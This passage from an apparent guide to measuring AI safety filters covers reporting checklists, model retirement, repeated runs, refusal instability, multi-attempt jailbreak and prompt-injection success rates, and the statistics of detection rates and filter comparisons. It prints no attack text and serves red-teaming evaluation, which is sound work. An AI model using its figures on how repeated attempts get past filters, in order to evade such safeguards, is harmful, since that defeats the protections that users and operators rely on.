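| Every applicable setting, in the full text | 36 of 3,052 | 1.2% |

The two rows on reasoning cover only papers that tested models with a reasoning mode. The share of papers that disclosed dates also varied by field, from 28% in medicine to 5% in programming.

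The missing dates made the audit's main result less certain. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best available at the time on an index of AI capability. When a paper gave no date, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or when the model was released if that was later. The median gap was 10.45 points, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, it was 3.52 points. These are different sets of papers, so wrong assumptions about dates may not explain the whole difference.

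An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. The equivalent in a safety report would be testing one filter with reasoning off and concluding that "AI filters miss new jailbreaks".

The audit's keyword search found only about 60% of the relevant papers in the two topics that Gringras and Salahshoor checked. The full texts were not a random sample, and about half were medical. The two human coders agreed less often than planned on which model was a paper's main subject, and the audit continued even though its rules required a pause. The disclosure rates don't depend on the assumed dates, but they do depend on how accurately the language model read the papers. The audit doesn't show that any paper's result was wrong.

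### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. The table applies version 1.2 to the supplier's test.

| Item | What the supplier would state |
|---|---|
| 1. Exact model version | The snapshot name or hash of each model |
| 2. Provider and access method | Official API, cloud host, reseller or chat website |
| 3. Evaluation dates | The first and last day of testing |
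| 4. Tier within the model family, and reason for choosing it | Why it tested the small model and not the flagship |
| 5. Type of capability claimed | Whether the result is about the best available model or only this tier |
| 6. Comparator | The competing filter or human reviewers, with any version |
| 7. Reasoning mode | On or off |
| 8. Reasoning effort | The effort level or token limit |
| 9. Tools and retrieval | Whether the model could search the web or read files |
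| 10. Scaffolding and turns | Any agent program around the model, and whether attacks lasted several turns |
| 11. Prompting strategy | The instructions and any worked examples |
| 12. Sampling settings and number of runs | The temperature and the repeats per prompt |
| 13. Match between conclusion and evidence | "Caught 48 of these 50 attacks", not "stops jailbreaks" |

The paper recommends that journals reject any submission that lacks item 1, item 5 or, where it applies, item 7. The checklist's separate specification uses items 1 and 3, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge they have not reconciled the two rules. The second rule is better for a filter test because a date can help readers work out which snapshot an alias pointed to.

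The checklist is designed for a study of one model's abilities and has no items specifically about the judge, the policy text or other active safeguards. The supplier should add items for these and repeat the relevant items for every model in the test. STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, also calls for the model version.

### When the model is no longer available

Once every host has withdrawn a closed model, nobody outside the company can exactly repeat a test of it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) used 15 named models in tests that ended on 11 June 2026, and ten were unavailable by 17 August. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that a third of papers on closed models depended on a model that had already been shut down. Only 14% of mentions of major providers' models gave an exact snapshot, so readers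 often can't tell whether the tested version still exists.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) points out that even exact versions, dates and prompts don't solve this problem. There are also obstacles besides retirement. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) started with 69 articles that used OpenAI's services and partly reproduced only two, mostly because of problems common in other software engineering studies.

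Another host may keep a model available after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. A test on another host is useful, but that host's safeguards or numerical precision may differ from the developer's.

Stored outputs preserve much of the evidence. For each request, the supplier should save the full prompt, the response, the filter's score and verdict, the judge's label, the model name returned by the API, and the time. Others can then recalculate the rates, correct labels, try another judge or threshold, and run a new filter on the saved prompts and responses.

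They can't measure the old system's delay, try new attacks on it or see how much its answers vary between repeated runs. They also can't tell what the protected model would have done with the 48 attacks that the filter blocked, unless the supplier ran those attacks without the filter and saved the responses.

If the provider announces a retirement date, the supplier should run the old and new snapshots on the same prompts while both are available. The supplier could also include a downloadable model in every test and save a copy of its weights. If results for that model stay the same while those for the hosted model change, the hosted model is the likely cause.

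## How many times should each test prompt be run?

A language model can refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in the next, even if its version and settings stay the same. The supplier ran each of its 50 attacks once, so its 96% detection rate doesn't show whether the filter always misses the same two attacks or sometimes misses any of a larger group. Repeats (several responses to the same prompt under the same settings) can distinguish these cases, but they can't make up for too few prompts.

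### Why the same prompt can get different answers

To choose the next token, a model gives every candidate a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature. The system then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose at temperature 1 the model has an 80% chance of starting its reply with "I", as in "I can't help with that", and a 20% chance of starting with "Sure". At temperature 0.5, the chance of "I" rises to 94%, and at 0.3 it rises to 99%. The first word can determine whether the model refuses, because each later token depends on the earlier ones. Temperature zero removes this random choice, although batch size can still change which token scores highest.

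A random seed is the number that starts the sequence of random picks. Fixing it can make a run repeatable, but doesn't show what results other seeds would have given.

The protected model, the filter and the judge can all add randomness, and a repeat should rerun each one that does. A filter that uses a rule list or a small classifier almost always gives the same verdict on the same text, so repeats add little if it only checks prompts. Repeats are necessary if it checks the model's answers, because those may differ between runs.

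### How often refusals change

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 responses in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

The share of prompts that received more than one label across the 20 responses ranged from 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B to 27.7% for Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 8B also had the highest refusal rate, at 92.5%, so a model that refuses more often isn't necessarily more consistent. With the temperature fixed, labels changed on an average of 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

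Some of these changes were minor. Across the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label on average, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial help as a refusal. The judge caused other changes. For Qwen2.5 7B at temperature zero, at least nine of the 81 prompts with changed labels had five identical responses, so only the judge's verdict varied.

Larsen also checked how often a few runs of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same label as the majority of five:

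| Temperature | One run | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

These figures look somewhat better than they should because the majority of five includes the runs being compared with it. Larsen recommends collecting at least three responses per prompt and reporting a measure of stability alongside the average. Larsen also recommends lower temperatures for safety-critical uses and voting among several responses for high-stakes decisions.

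Three responses may be enough to find the most common label, but they can easily miss an occasional failure. If a filter blocks a prompt 80% of the time, there is a 51% chance that it will block all three attempts. Even with ten attempts, the chance that it will block them all is 11%. A majority label also counts a prompt as refused if the model answers it in two runs out of five.

The share of prompts whose verdict changes between repeats rises with the number of repeats. If 20% of prompts have an 80% chance of being blocked and the rest always get the same verdict, about 13% of all prompts will show a change over five repeats, and almost 20% will over 20 repeats. Reports should therefore give the number of repeats beside this share.

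The study covers refusals by fairly small chat models, so its percentages don't apply directly to safety filters or larger models. Its first version listed BeaverTails as the source of the prompts, but the revised version lists AdvBench and HarmBench. The revised version is the better one to use for repeating the study.

### Variation between prompts and between repeats

A measured detection rate can differ from the true one for two reasons. Some prompts are harder to detect than others, so a different set of 50 would give a different average. The filter may also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of variance. For n prompts with k repeats each, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

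$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/k}{n}}$$

Here σ_b² is the variance between prompts and σ_w² is the average variance within a prompt. The formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample of similar prompts and that repeats of the same prompt are independent.

Suppose the supplier's filter always blocks 40 of the 50 attacks and blocks each of the other ten 80% of the time. The mean is (40 × 1 + 10 × 0.8) / 50 = 96%. The variance between prompts is the average squared distance from that mean:

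$$\sigma_b^2 = 0.8 \times 0.04^2 + 0.2 \times 0.16^2 = 0.0064$$

If the filter blocks a prompt with probability p, the variance within that prompt is p(1 − p). This is zero for the 40 reliable cases and 0.16 for the other ten, so the average is 0.032. The standard error with one repeat is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0064 + 0.032}{50}} = 2.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

With ten repeats, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0064 + 0.0032}{50}} = 1.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

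The table compares this filter with another that also averages 96% but always blocks 48 of the attacks and never blocks the other two.

| Repeats per prompt | Standard error if ten prompts sometimes get through | Standard error if two prompts always get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 1.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Unlimited | 1.1 points | 2.8 points |

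A single run can't distinguish a filter that fails on the same prompts every time from one that fails on different prompts each time, although they need different fixes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the same point about agents and recommends running each task several times. Developers can study and fix a failure that happens every time, but it is harder to prepare for failures that occur on different tasks in each run. The researchers ran each task five times.

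More repeats can't replace more prompts. For the first filter, running 50 prompts ten times each takes 500 requests and gives a standard error of 1.4 points. Running 500 similar prompts once each also takes 500 requests but gives a standard error of 0.9 points. Even unlimited repeats of the original 50 prompts would only reduce the error to 1.1 points.

The supplier also can't treat ten repeats of 50 prompts as 500 independent results. That would give a standard error of 0.9 points, but the correct figure for similar prompts is 1.4.

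*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two instructions. For a typical model, treating all runs as independent made the confidence interval about half as wide as it should have been for generalizing to new problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the correct interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most, because about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. The test used a low temperature of 0.3, so repeats could be more useful at higher temperatures.

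### Choosing the number of repeats

New prompts may be more expensive than repeats because someone has to write and label them. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the number of repeats that minimizes the standard error for a fixed budget:

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} \times \frac{\text{cost of a new prompt}}{\text{cost of one run}}}$$

In the supplier's example, the variance within prompts is five times the variance between them. If a new prompt costs as much as 20 runs, the best number of runs per prompt is √(5 × 20) = 10. If it costs as much as five runs, the best number is five. In the programming test, the variance within problems was 0.28 times the variance between them, so if a new problem cost as much as 20 runs, the best number would be two or three.

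The supplier can estimate these variances with a small pilot. For each prompt, it multiplies the share of repeats that the filter blocked by the share that it allowed, and then by k / (k − 1). The average over all prompts estimates σ_w². To estimate σ_b², it takes the variance of the prompts' detection rates and subtracts the estimate of σ_w² divided by k. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three repeats for the pilot. Five would be better for a filter that rarely misses, since three would reveal only about half of the ten unreliable prompts in the example.

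Lowering the temperature makes verdicts more consistent, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. Suppose the invented filter writes "unsafe" or "safe" as its first token, and the ten unreliable prompts have an 80% chance of "unsafe" at the temperature customers use. At temperature zero, the filter would block all ten every time. The supplier would report a detection rate of 100%, but customers would get 96%. To give customers the higher rate, the supplier would have to lower the temperature in the product as well.

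A better option for such a filter is to read the probability of "unsafe" directly, as Miller suggests for tests with one-token answers. A single calculation gives the 80%, so no repeats are needed. This doesn't work if the filter writes out its reasoning first, because different reasoning can lead to different probabilities.

Asking the same judge to rate the same response many times also has limited value. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that repeats average out random variation but not the effect of a fixed choice, such as the model or scoring method. The supplier has to try another judge to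 find out how much the result depends on the judge.

### How many attempts does the attacker get?

A filter that blocks 96% of single attempts may perform much worse against someone who keeps trying. If every attempt has the same probability p of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With a 1% chance per attempt, this reaches about 60% after 90 attempts, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates.

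In the supplier's example, 40 prompts never get through and ten have a 20% chance on each attempt. Over ten independent attempts, each of those ten has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of getting through at least once. On average, about nine of the 50 prompts, or 18%, get through at least once. The model behind the filter might still refuse some of them, so the 18% isn't the attack success rate.

The correct method is to apply the formula to each prompt separately and average the results, which gives 18%. Applying it to the average chance of 4% would give 34%, because that treats every prompt as equally likely to get through.

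Real tests can show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan that measured how often strong prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares both cases with the formula.

| Attempts | Invented filter | Formula with 4% | Claude Opus 4.5, measured | Formula with 4.7% |
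|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 18% | 34% | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 20% | 98% | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate at 100 attempts is far below the formula's 99%. Some attacks may have had almost no chance of success, or repeated attempts may have tended to fail together. The success rate for one attempt therefore can't reliably predict the rate for 100.

Repeated attempts may not be independent, and a refusal can make the next attempt either more or less likely to succeed. Someone who learns from each refusal may have a better chance the next time, while a filter that stores its verdicts may block an identical prompt every time. An operator may also suspend an account after several blocked requests. The supplier should test the number of attempts that its customers' systems would allow.

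*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns against comparing a method's best result from 392 attempts with another method's single attempt. It likens this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the number of attempts before the test and reporting success per attempt and over all attempts.

The report should also state whether testing stopped after the first success. Suppose the supplier allows up to ten attempts per prompt but stops when one gets through. The 40 reliable cases each use all ten attempts, while the other ten average about 4.5. Dividing total successes by total attempts then gives about 2%, half the true rate of 4% per attempt, because the prompts most likely to get through receive the fewest attempts.

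Not all developers report results for repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 safety document for Claude Opus 4.8 gave prompt-injection results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one test, while OpenAI's April document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score.

### The test prompts and others like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on all similar questions (generalized accuracy).

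For the invented filter, benchmark accuracy is the detection rate on these 50 attacks over unlimited repeats. One pass doesn't measure it exactly, because ten of the verdicts can change. A second pass could easily catch 46 or 50 attacks instead of 48. Differences between prompts don't add uncertainty here because the set is fixed, so the standard error is

$$SE_{\text{fixed set}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}}$$

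The standard error of the detection rate on the test prompts themselves is 2.5 points with one repeat and 0.8 with ten, and it approaches zero as repeats increase. The standard error for similar attacks remains at least 1.1 points. The supplier should therefore state which rate its error refers to. The smaller error is suitable for checking whether an update changed the verdicts on a standard set, but customers need the larger one because they will receive other attacks.

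Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three sets of questions: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They compared simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of each system and the difficulty of each question together. Applied to filters, a basic version is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - d$$

Here p is the chance that the filter blocks a prompt, a is the filter's ability and d is the prompt's difficulty. The model treats difficulties as random draws from a bell curve centered on zero. A filter with an ability of 3 would block a prompt of average difficulty 95% of the time and a prompt with a difficulty of 2 only 73% of the time.

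The mixed models and the simple averages gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed models had narrower confidence intervals. NIST notes that the narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. It also found that some pairs of LLMs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Mixed models can also separate consistent failures from random ones. The tested models averaged about 83% on both word problems about simple tables and questions about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy results, the table results were more consistent on the same question and differed more between questions. Difficulty estimates could also help find bad test items for a filter. If every filter allows a prompt labeled "attack", the label may be wrong.

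The bell curve is a poor fit for the invented filter because the filter's prompts form two separate groups, and 40 of them have a detection rate of 100%, for which the logarithm is infinite. The supplier would need to check whether the fitted model reproduces this pattern before relying on the model's narrower interval.

### The bootstrap and HiBayES

The bootstrap is a simpler way to estimate uncertainty. Engineers at the job-search company Indeed recommend this procedure for tests with repeats:

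1. Draw prompts at random from the test until there are as many as in the original set. The same prompt can appear more than once.
2. Keep all the repeats for each chosen prompt and calculate the detection rate.
3. Do this several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

The procedure requires prompts that are independent and representative of the traffic of interest, but their difficulties don't have to follow a bell curve.

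Indeed checked the interval with simulated data for a system with a true accuracy of 70%. With 200 inputs and five repeats each, it contained the true accuracy in 95.2% of trials and was 5.9 percentage points wide on average. With one run per input, the average width was 12.7 points. Repeats helped this much because the simulated inputs varied very little in difficulty.

Applying the bootstrap to the majority verdict for each input failed. With five repeats, none of the intervals contained 70%, because a majority vote is more accurate than a single answer. Likewise, if the supplier of the invented filter counted the majority of five verdicts for each prompt, it would report about 98.8% instead of 96%. That figure is correct only if the product also runs the filter five times and takes a vote.

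The bootstrap has a serious weakness for small tests. If the filter blocks every attack, every new sample also has a detection rate of 100%, so the interval has no width. The usual normal approximation also has problems, giving an upper limit of 101% for one run of the supplier's 50 prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that normal-approximation intervals are usually much too narrow for small tests and advise against using them with fewer than a few hundred items.

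HiBayES, a method and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, is designed for small tests with several levels, such as repeats within tasks and tasks within topics. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends the method even when a group has fewer than 20 results. The method combines the data with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before the test. It also uses partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate toward the average of the others, usually most for small groups.

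Suppose the supplier's attacks cover five topics with ten attacks each. The filter blocks all ten in four topics but only eight of the ten about weapons. If the model gives the information from other topics the same weight as 25 results with a 96% detection rate, the estimate for weapons becomes

$$\frac{8 + 24}{10 + 25} = 91\%$$

The estimate for each of the other topics becomes 34 / 35 = 97%, which is more cautious than claiming 100% from ten attacks. But if the filter really is weak on weapons, partial pooling makes the problem look smaller. The supplier should publish the raw result of 8 out of 10 beside the pooled estimate of 91%, and show how much the estimate changes with other reasonable priors.

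The extra modeling is less useful with large samples. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES gave 95% intervals of 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. The paper describes conventional error bars as much narrower, but those bars show only one standard error. Conventional 95% intervals would be about 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, almost the same as those from HiBayES.

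HiBayES is more helpful when a test is expensive and its results vary widely between tasks. UK AISI used it on a test of agents with only ten repeats per task, in which models solved some tasks every time and others never. *HiBayES* reports that the method handled this variation well. A version that allowed success rates to vary more widely fitted the results better than a simpler one.

| | Bootstrap over prompts | HiBayES |
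|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | Independent, representative prompts | A suitable statistical model, reasonable priors and groups similar enough to share information |
| Best use | One average from a few hundred prompts or more | Separate estimates for small or unequal groups |
| Main risk | Too little uncertainty when failures are rare or absent | Hiding a weak group or relying on a poor model |
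| Work required | A short script | Choosing a model and priors, then checking the fit |

The supplier can use the bootstrap for a single detection rate from 500 prompts. If it wants to publish a rate for each of five topics with only ten attacks per topic, HiBayES is worth the extra work, though adding more attacks on each topic would make the results depend less on the prior.

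## How uncertain is a detection rate, and when is one filter better than another?

The supplier's filter caught 48 of 50 attacks, but on another 50 attacks of the same kind it might have caught 45 or all 50. A confidence interval for the detection rate shows how much the result could vary by chance. The calculations below assume one verdict per prompt, with no repeats.

### Three intervals for 48 out of 50

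The simplest method assumes that the error in the measured rate follows a bell curve, or normal distribution. For a measured rate p and n prompts, the 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 48 out of 50, this gives 96% ± 5.4 points, or 90.6% to 101.4%. The formula gives an impossible upper end, above 100%, whenever a filter misses one, two or three attacks out of 50.

The Wilson interval calculates the expected error from each possible true rate instead of from the measured one. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured rate. With z = 1.96, the formula is

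$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. If a filter catches 48 of 50 attacks, the lower end of the 95% interval is the true detection rate at which it would catch 48 or more only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would catch 48 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

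| Method | 95% interval for 48 out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Normal formula | 90.6% to 101.4% |
| Wilson | 86.5% to 98.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 86.3% to 99.5% |

The lower end of the interval matters most to a customer. If 10,000 similar attacks reach the filter, it could miss up to about 940 according to the normal formula, or about 1,350 according to the Wilson interval. With 480 catches out of 500, the Wilson interval would narrow to 93.9%–97.4%.

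### Why the normal formula fails on small tests

Much of the current advice on error bars for language models comes from Miller. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary for general readers, recommends that testers report a standard error with each score, adjust it when questions are related, reduce random variation within each question, compare models question by question, and calculate in advance how many questions they need.

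Miller uses the normal formula for 95% intervals. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Fifty results with two misses are too few for this approximation to work well.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the normal formula on 80,000 simulated sets of results. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, then simulated 200 tests of each length (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) for each accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals came much closer to 95%.

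The problem is worse for filters because their detection rates are often close to 100%. If the true rate is 96%, the normal interval from 50 attacks contains it only 87% of the time. This is mainly because 13% of such tests have no misses, and the formula then gives a zero-width interval at 100%. The Wilson interval contains the true rate 95% of the time.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran separate simulations and also recommends the Wilson interval. With 50 simulated results, the normal interval contained the true rate 87.5% of the time and the Wilson interval 95.2%. The normal interval did better on small samples from real benchmarks, at 92.9% for 50 items and 94.9% for 100. It may therefore be adequate for a test of 100 items with a moderate score, but the Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate with standard software.

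Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary. However, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 95% of the time only on average. In Arawjo's least favorable simulation, it did so 90.8% of the time, while Clopper-Pearson never fell below 95%. A supplier that guarantees a minimum detection rate in a contract should use Clopper-Pearson, and Wilson is better for most other reports.

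### What zero false alarms can show

The supplier's filter raised no false alarms on 100 harmless prompts. If its true false alarm rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce no false alarms only 5% of the time. For n prompts, this means

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is approximately −f, so

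$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a filter wrongly blocks none of 100 harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 30,000 wrongly blocked requests in every million harmless ones. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of prompts to get a one-sided 95% upper limit. The upper end of the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is slightly higher, at 3.6%.

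The table shows how many harmless prompts a supplier needs to support a lower limit, and how the number rises if the filter raises one false alarm.

| False alarm rate below | Prompts needed with no false alarms | Prompts needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 |

These are minimum numbers, and a good filter can still fail the test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, it has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms in 3,000 prompts. A supplier that wants to show a rate below 0.1% should therefore plan for a larger test.

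The rule also applies to missed attacks. A filter that catches all 50 attacks in a test could still miss 6% of similar ones.

### Reworded prompts are not independent

All these formulas assume that each prompt adds independent evidence. Test writers often take a few attacks and reword each several times, which breaks this assumption. A filter that flags one request for a phishing email will probably flag four rewordings of it, so the extra versions add little information.

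Miller recommends clustered standard errors for related questions. They treat each group of related questions as one unit:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c d_c^2}$$

Here d_c is the number of versions of original attack c that the filter caught, minus the number it would have caught at its overall detection rate. If the filter tends to catch all versions of an attack or miss them all, these differences are large and the standard error grows.

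Suppose the 50 attacks are five versions each of ten originals, and the filter misses all five versions of one original, so its detection rate is 90%. The ordinary standard error is 4.2 percentage points, but the clustered standard error is 9.5, the same as for a test with ten attacks. If the supplier's two misses were versions of the same original, clustering would raise the supplier's standard error from 2.8 to 3.8 points.

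Miller found that clustering made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.1 times as large on another reading test. A threefold increase means the test is only as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much scores on school mathematics problems vary when several problems come from the same template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 100 problems from ten templates, ten from each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so the share of them that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

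A standard formula gives the number of independent prompts that a clustered test is worth:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

m is the number of versions of each original, and ρ is the correlation between results for versions of the same original. Qiu estimated a ρ of 0.74 for the mathematics templates. If the supplier's rewordings were as closely related, its 50 attacks would give about as much information as 13 independent ones. For programming tasks from the same software project, ρ was typically only 0.03. Because ρ varies this much, testers need to estimate it for their own prompts.

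The formula for clustered errors also needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tested a similar method, a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. With ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. In the programming test, they contained it 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, because a single project gives no information about how much projects differ. Qiu got much better results by estimating ρ from earlier data and widening the ordinary interval accordingly.

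Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that normal-approximation confidence intervals with clustered standard errors were too narrow in small tests. They recommend a Bayesian model that includes the groups. Writing more original attacks would help the supplier more than either correction. The supplier's report should give both the number of original attacks and the number of prompts.

### Comparing two filters on the same prompts

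Suppose the supplier tests its old filter and a new one on the same 200 attacks. The old filter catches 180 (90%) and the new one catches 188 (94%).

| | New filter caught | New filter missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter caught | 176 | 4 | 180 |
| Old filter missed | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 188 | 12 | 200 |

A p-value is the probability of observing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two filters were equally good. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

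McNemar's exact test uses only the 16 attacks on which the filters disagree, because the 184 on which they agree don't help to show which is better. If the filters were equally good, each of the 16 would be as likely to favor one filter as the other, and the chance that four or fewer would favor a given filter is 3.8%. Doubling this to allow for a difference in either direction gives p = 0.08.

A tester who treated the results as two separate samples of 200 attacks would get p = 0.14. That calculation allows for the chance that one filter received easier attacks, which could not happen here because both filters received the same attacks.

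The totals alone aren't enough for a paired test. Suppose the old filter caught 180 attacks and the new one caught 188. If the new filter caught everything the old one did and eight more, the p-value would be 0.008. If the old filter alone caught 12 attacks and the new one alone caught 20, it would be 0.22. The report should therefore include the full table or the individual verdicts.

The choice of test can also decide whether a result is significant. Arawjo recommends a less cautious version of McNemar's test called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. It gives p = 0.049 for the two filters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a similar case on a public leaderboard, where a gap of 0.46 points between two models had a p-value of 0.049 with one version of the test and 0.054 with another. The supplier should choose its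 test before it sees the results.

An interval for the difference in detection rates is more informative than a p-value. For small paired tests, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price method, which adds one to each of the two disagreement counts before applying a normal-approximation formula. For the two filters, the interval runs from −0.1 to 8.0 percentage points. The new filter is probably better, but the improvement could be negligible or large.

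Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for paired results. But in Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett-Price interval was much faster and more reliable in the worst cases, and the Bayesian method got worse above about 125 items.

### Choosing the number of prompts in advance

Power is the chance that a test will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For a paired comparison, the number of prompts needed is approximately

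$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(D - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the smallest difference the supplier wants to detect, and D is the share of prompts on which the filters disagree. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The supplier can estimate D from a small pilot.

The two filters disagreed on 8% of attacks. At that rate, the supplier would need:

| True difference | Attacks needed |
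|---|---|
| 4 points | 385 |
| 2 points | 1,560 |
| 1 point | 6,270 |

With only 200 attacks, the chance of detecting a 4-point difference is about 52%. In a similar example with different assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

Even very large tests can be too small to distinguish models with similar scores. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were too small for the test to detect with 80% power, and the number rose to six after allowing for clustering by subject.

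Pairing reduces the number of questions a test needs. In Kotawala's analysis of 40 model comparisons, the typical paired test needed less than half as many questions as one that treated the results as separate samples. Kotawala attributes the formula for separate samples to Miller, but Miller's published sample-size formula assumes pairing.

Kotawala also warns against using a sample-size calculator meant for separate samples and multiplying its answer by one minus the correlation between the models' results. Several popular calculators report the number of questions per model, so with them this shortcut gives about half the correct number. In one example, it gives 515 questions instead of the required 1,028.

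The supplier also has to decide in advance when to stop. If it checks the results at five equally spaced points and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, the chance of a false finding rises from 5% to about 14%.

### When a report makes many comparisons

A supplier that compares its filter with five competitors on four kinds of attack makes 20 comparisons. If all the filters were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be 64%. The supplier could then publish only that result and claim that its filter is "significantly better at detecting fraud".

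The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons a p-value has to be below 0.0025 to count as significant. Holm's method is less strict but controls the same risk. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 20, the next with 0.05 / 19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

These corrections can change many conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, reanalyzes a public comparison of language models and reports that a third of the gaps between neighboring ranks were not significant after correction.

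Arawjo considers Bonferroni too cautious when all the systems answer the same questions, because the comparisons are then closely related. For tests of at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf method, which accounts for this. Whichever method the supplier uses, the report should list every comparison made, including those that showed no difference.

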